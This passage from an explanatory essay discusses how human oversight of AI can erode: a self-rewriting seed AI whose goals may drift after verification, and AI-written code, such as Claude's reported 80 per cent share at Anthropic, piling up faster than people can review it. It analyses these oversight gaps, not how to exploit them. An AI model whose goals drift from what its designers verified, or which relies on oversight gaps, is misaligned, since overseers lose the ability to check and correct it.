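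This means that checking each rewrite of a seed AI would not have been enough. Even if its designers had shown that a new version had the same goals as the old one, the new version might later have learned something that changed how it acted on them. The tests covered short periods and used language models that are now old, so they show that such drift can happen, but not how common or how large it would be in other systems.

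### More code than anyone can read

People can also lose track of a fully readable program if an AI writes code faster than they can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 paper by He and colleagues, takes its title from this problem.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its shared projects in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. If Anthropic's programmers still wrote as much code by hand as before, the total would now be about five times as large. They probably write less and spend more time reviewing, so the real increase may be smaller. The self-reported figure doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code or how important each part was.

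The arrangement resembles the later stages of Yudkowsky's plan, although Claude isn't rewriting itself as a seed AI would. When an AI writes the code, people can learn how it works only by reading it. To judge a new piece, they also need to know the code around it, which the AI may have written too.

Suppose an AI writes 50,000 lines a day and its programmers can carefully read 10,000. After 100 days, they have four million unread lines. They could ask another AI to review or summarise the rest, but they would be trusting that AI's account. They could also limit the AI to their own reading speed, much as Lenat went through Eurisko's results each morning.

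This kind of loss of transparency is reversible, unlike the kind in Thompson's circuit. If the AI stopped writing code, the programmers in the example could catch up in 400 days. But a company with competitors would find it very hard to wait that long, and the programmers would have to be able to understand the code just by reading all of it.
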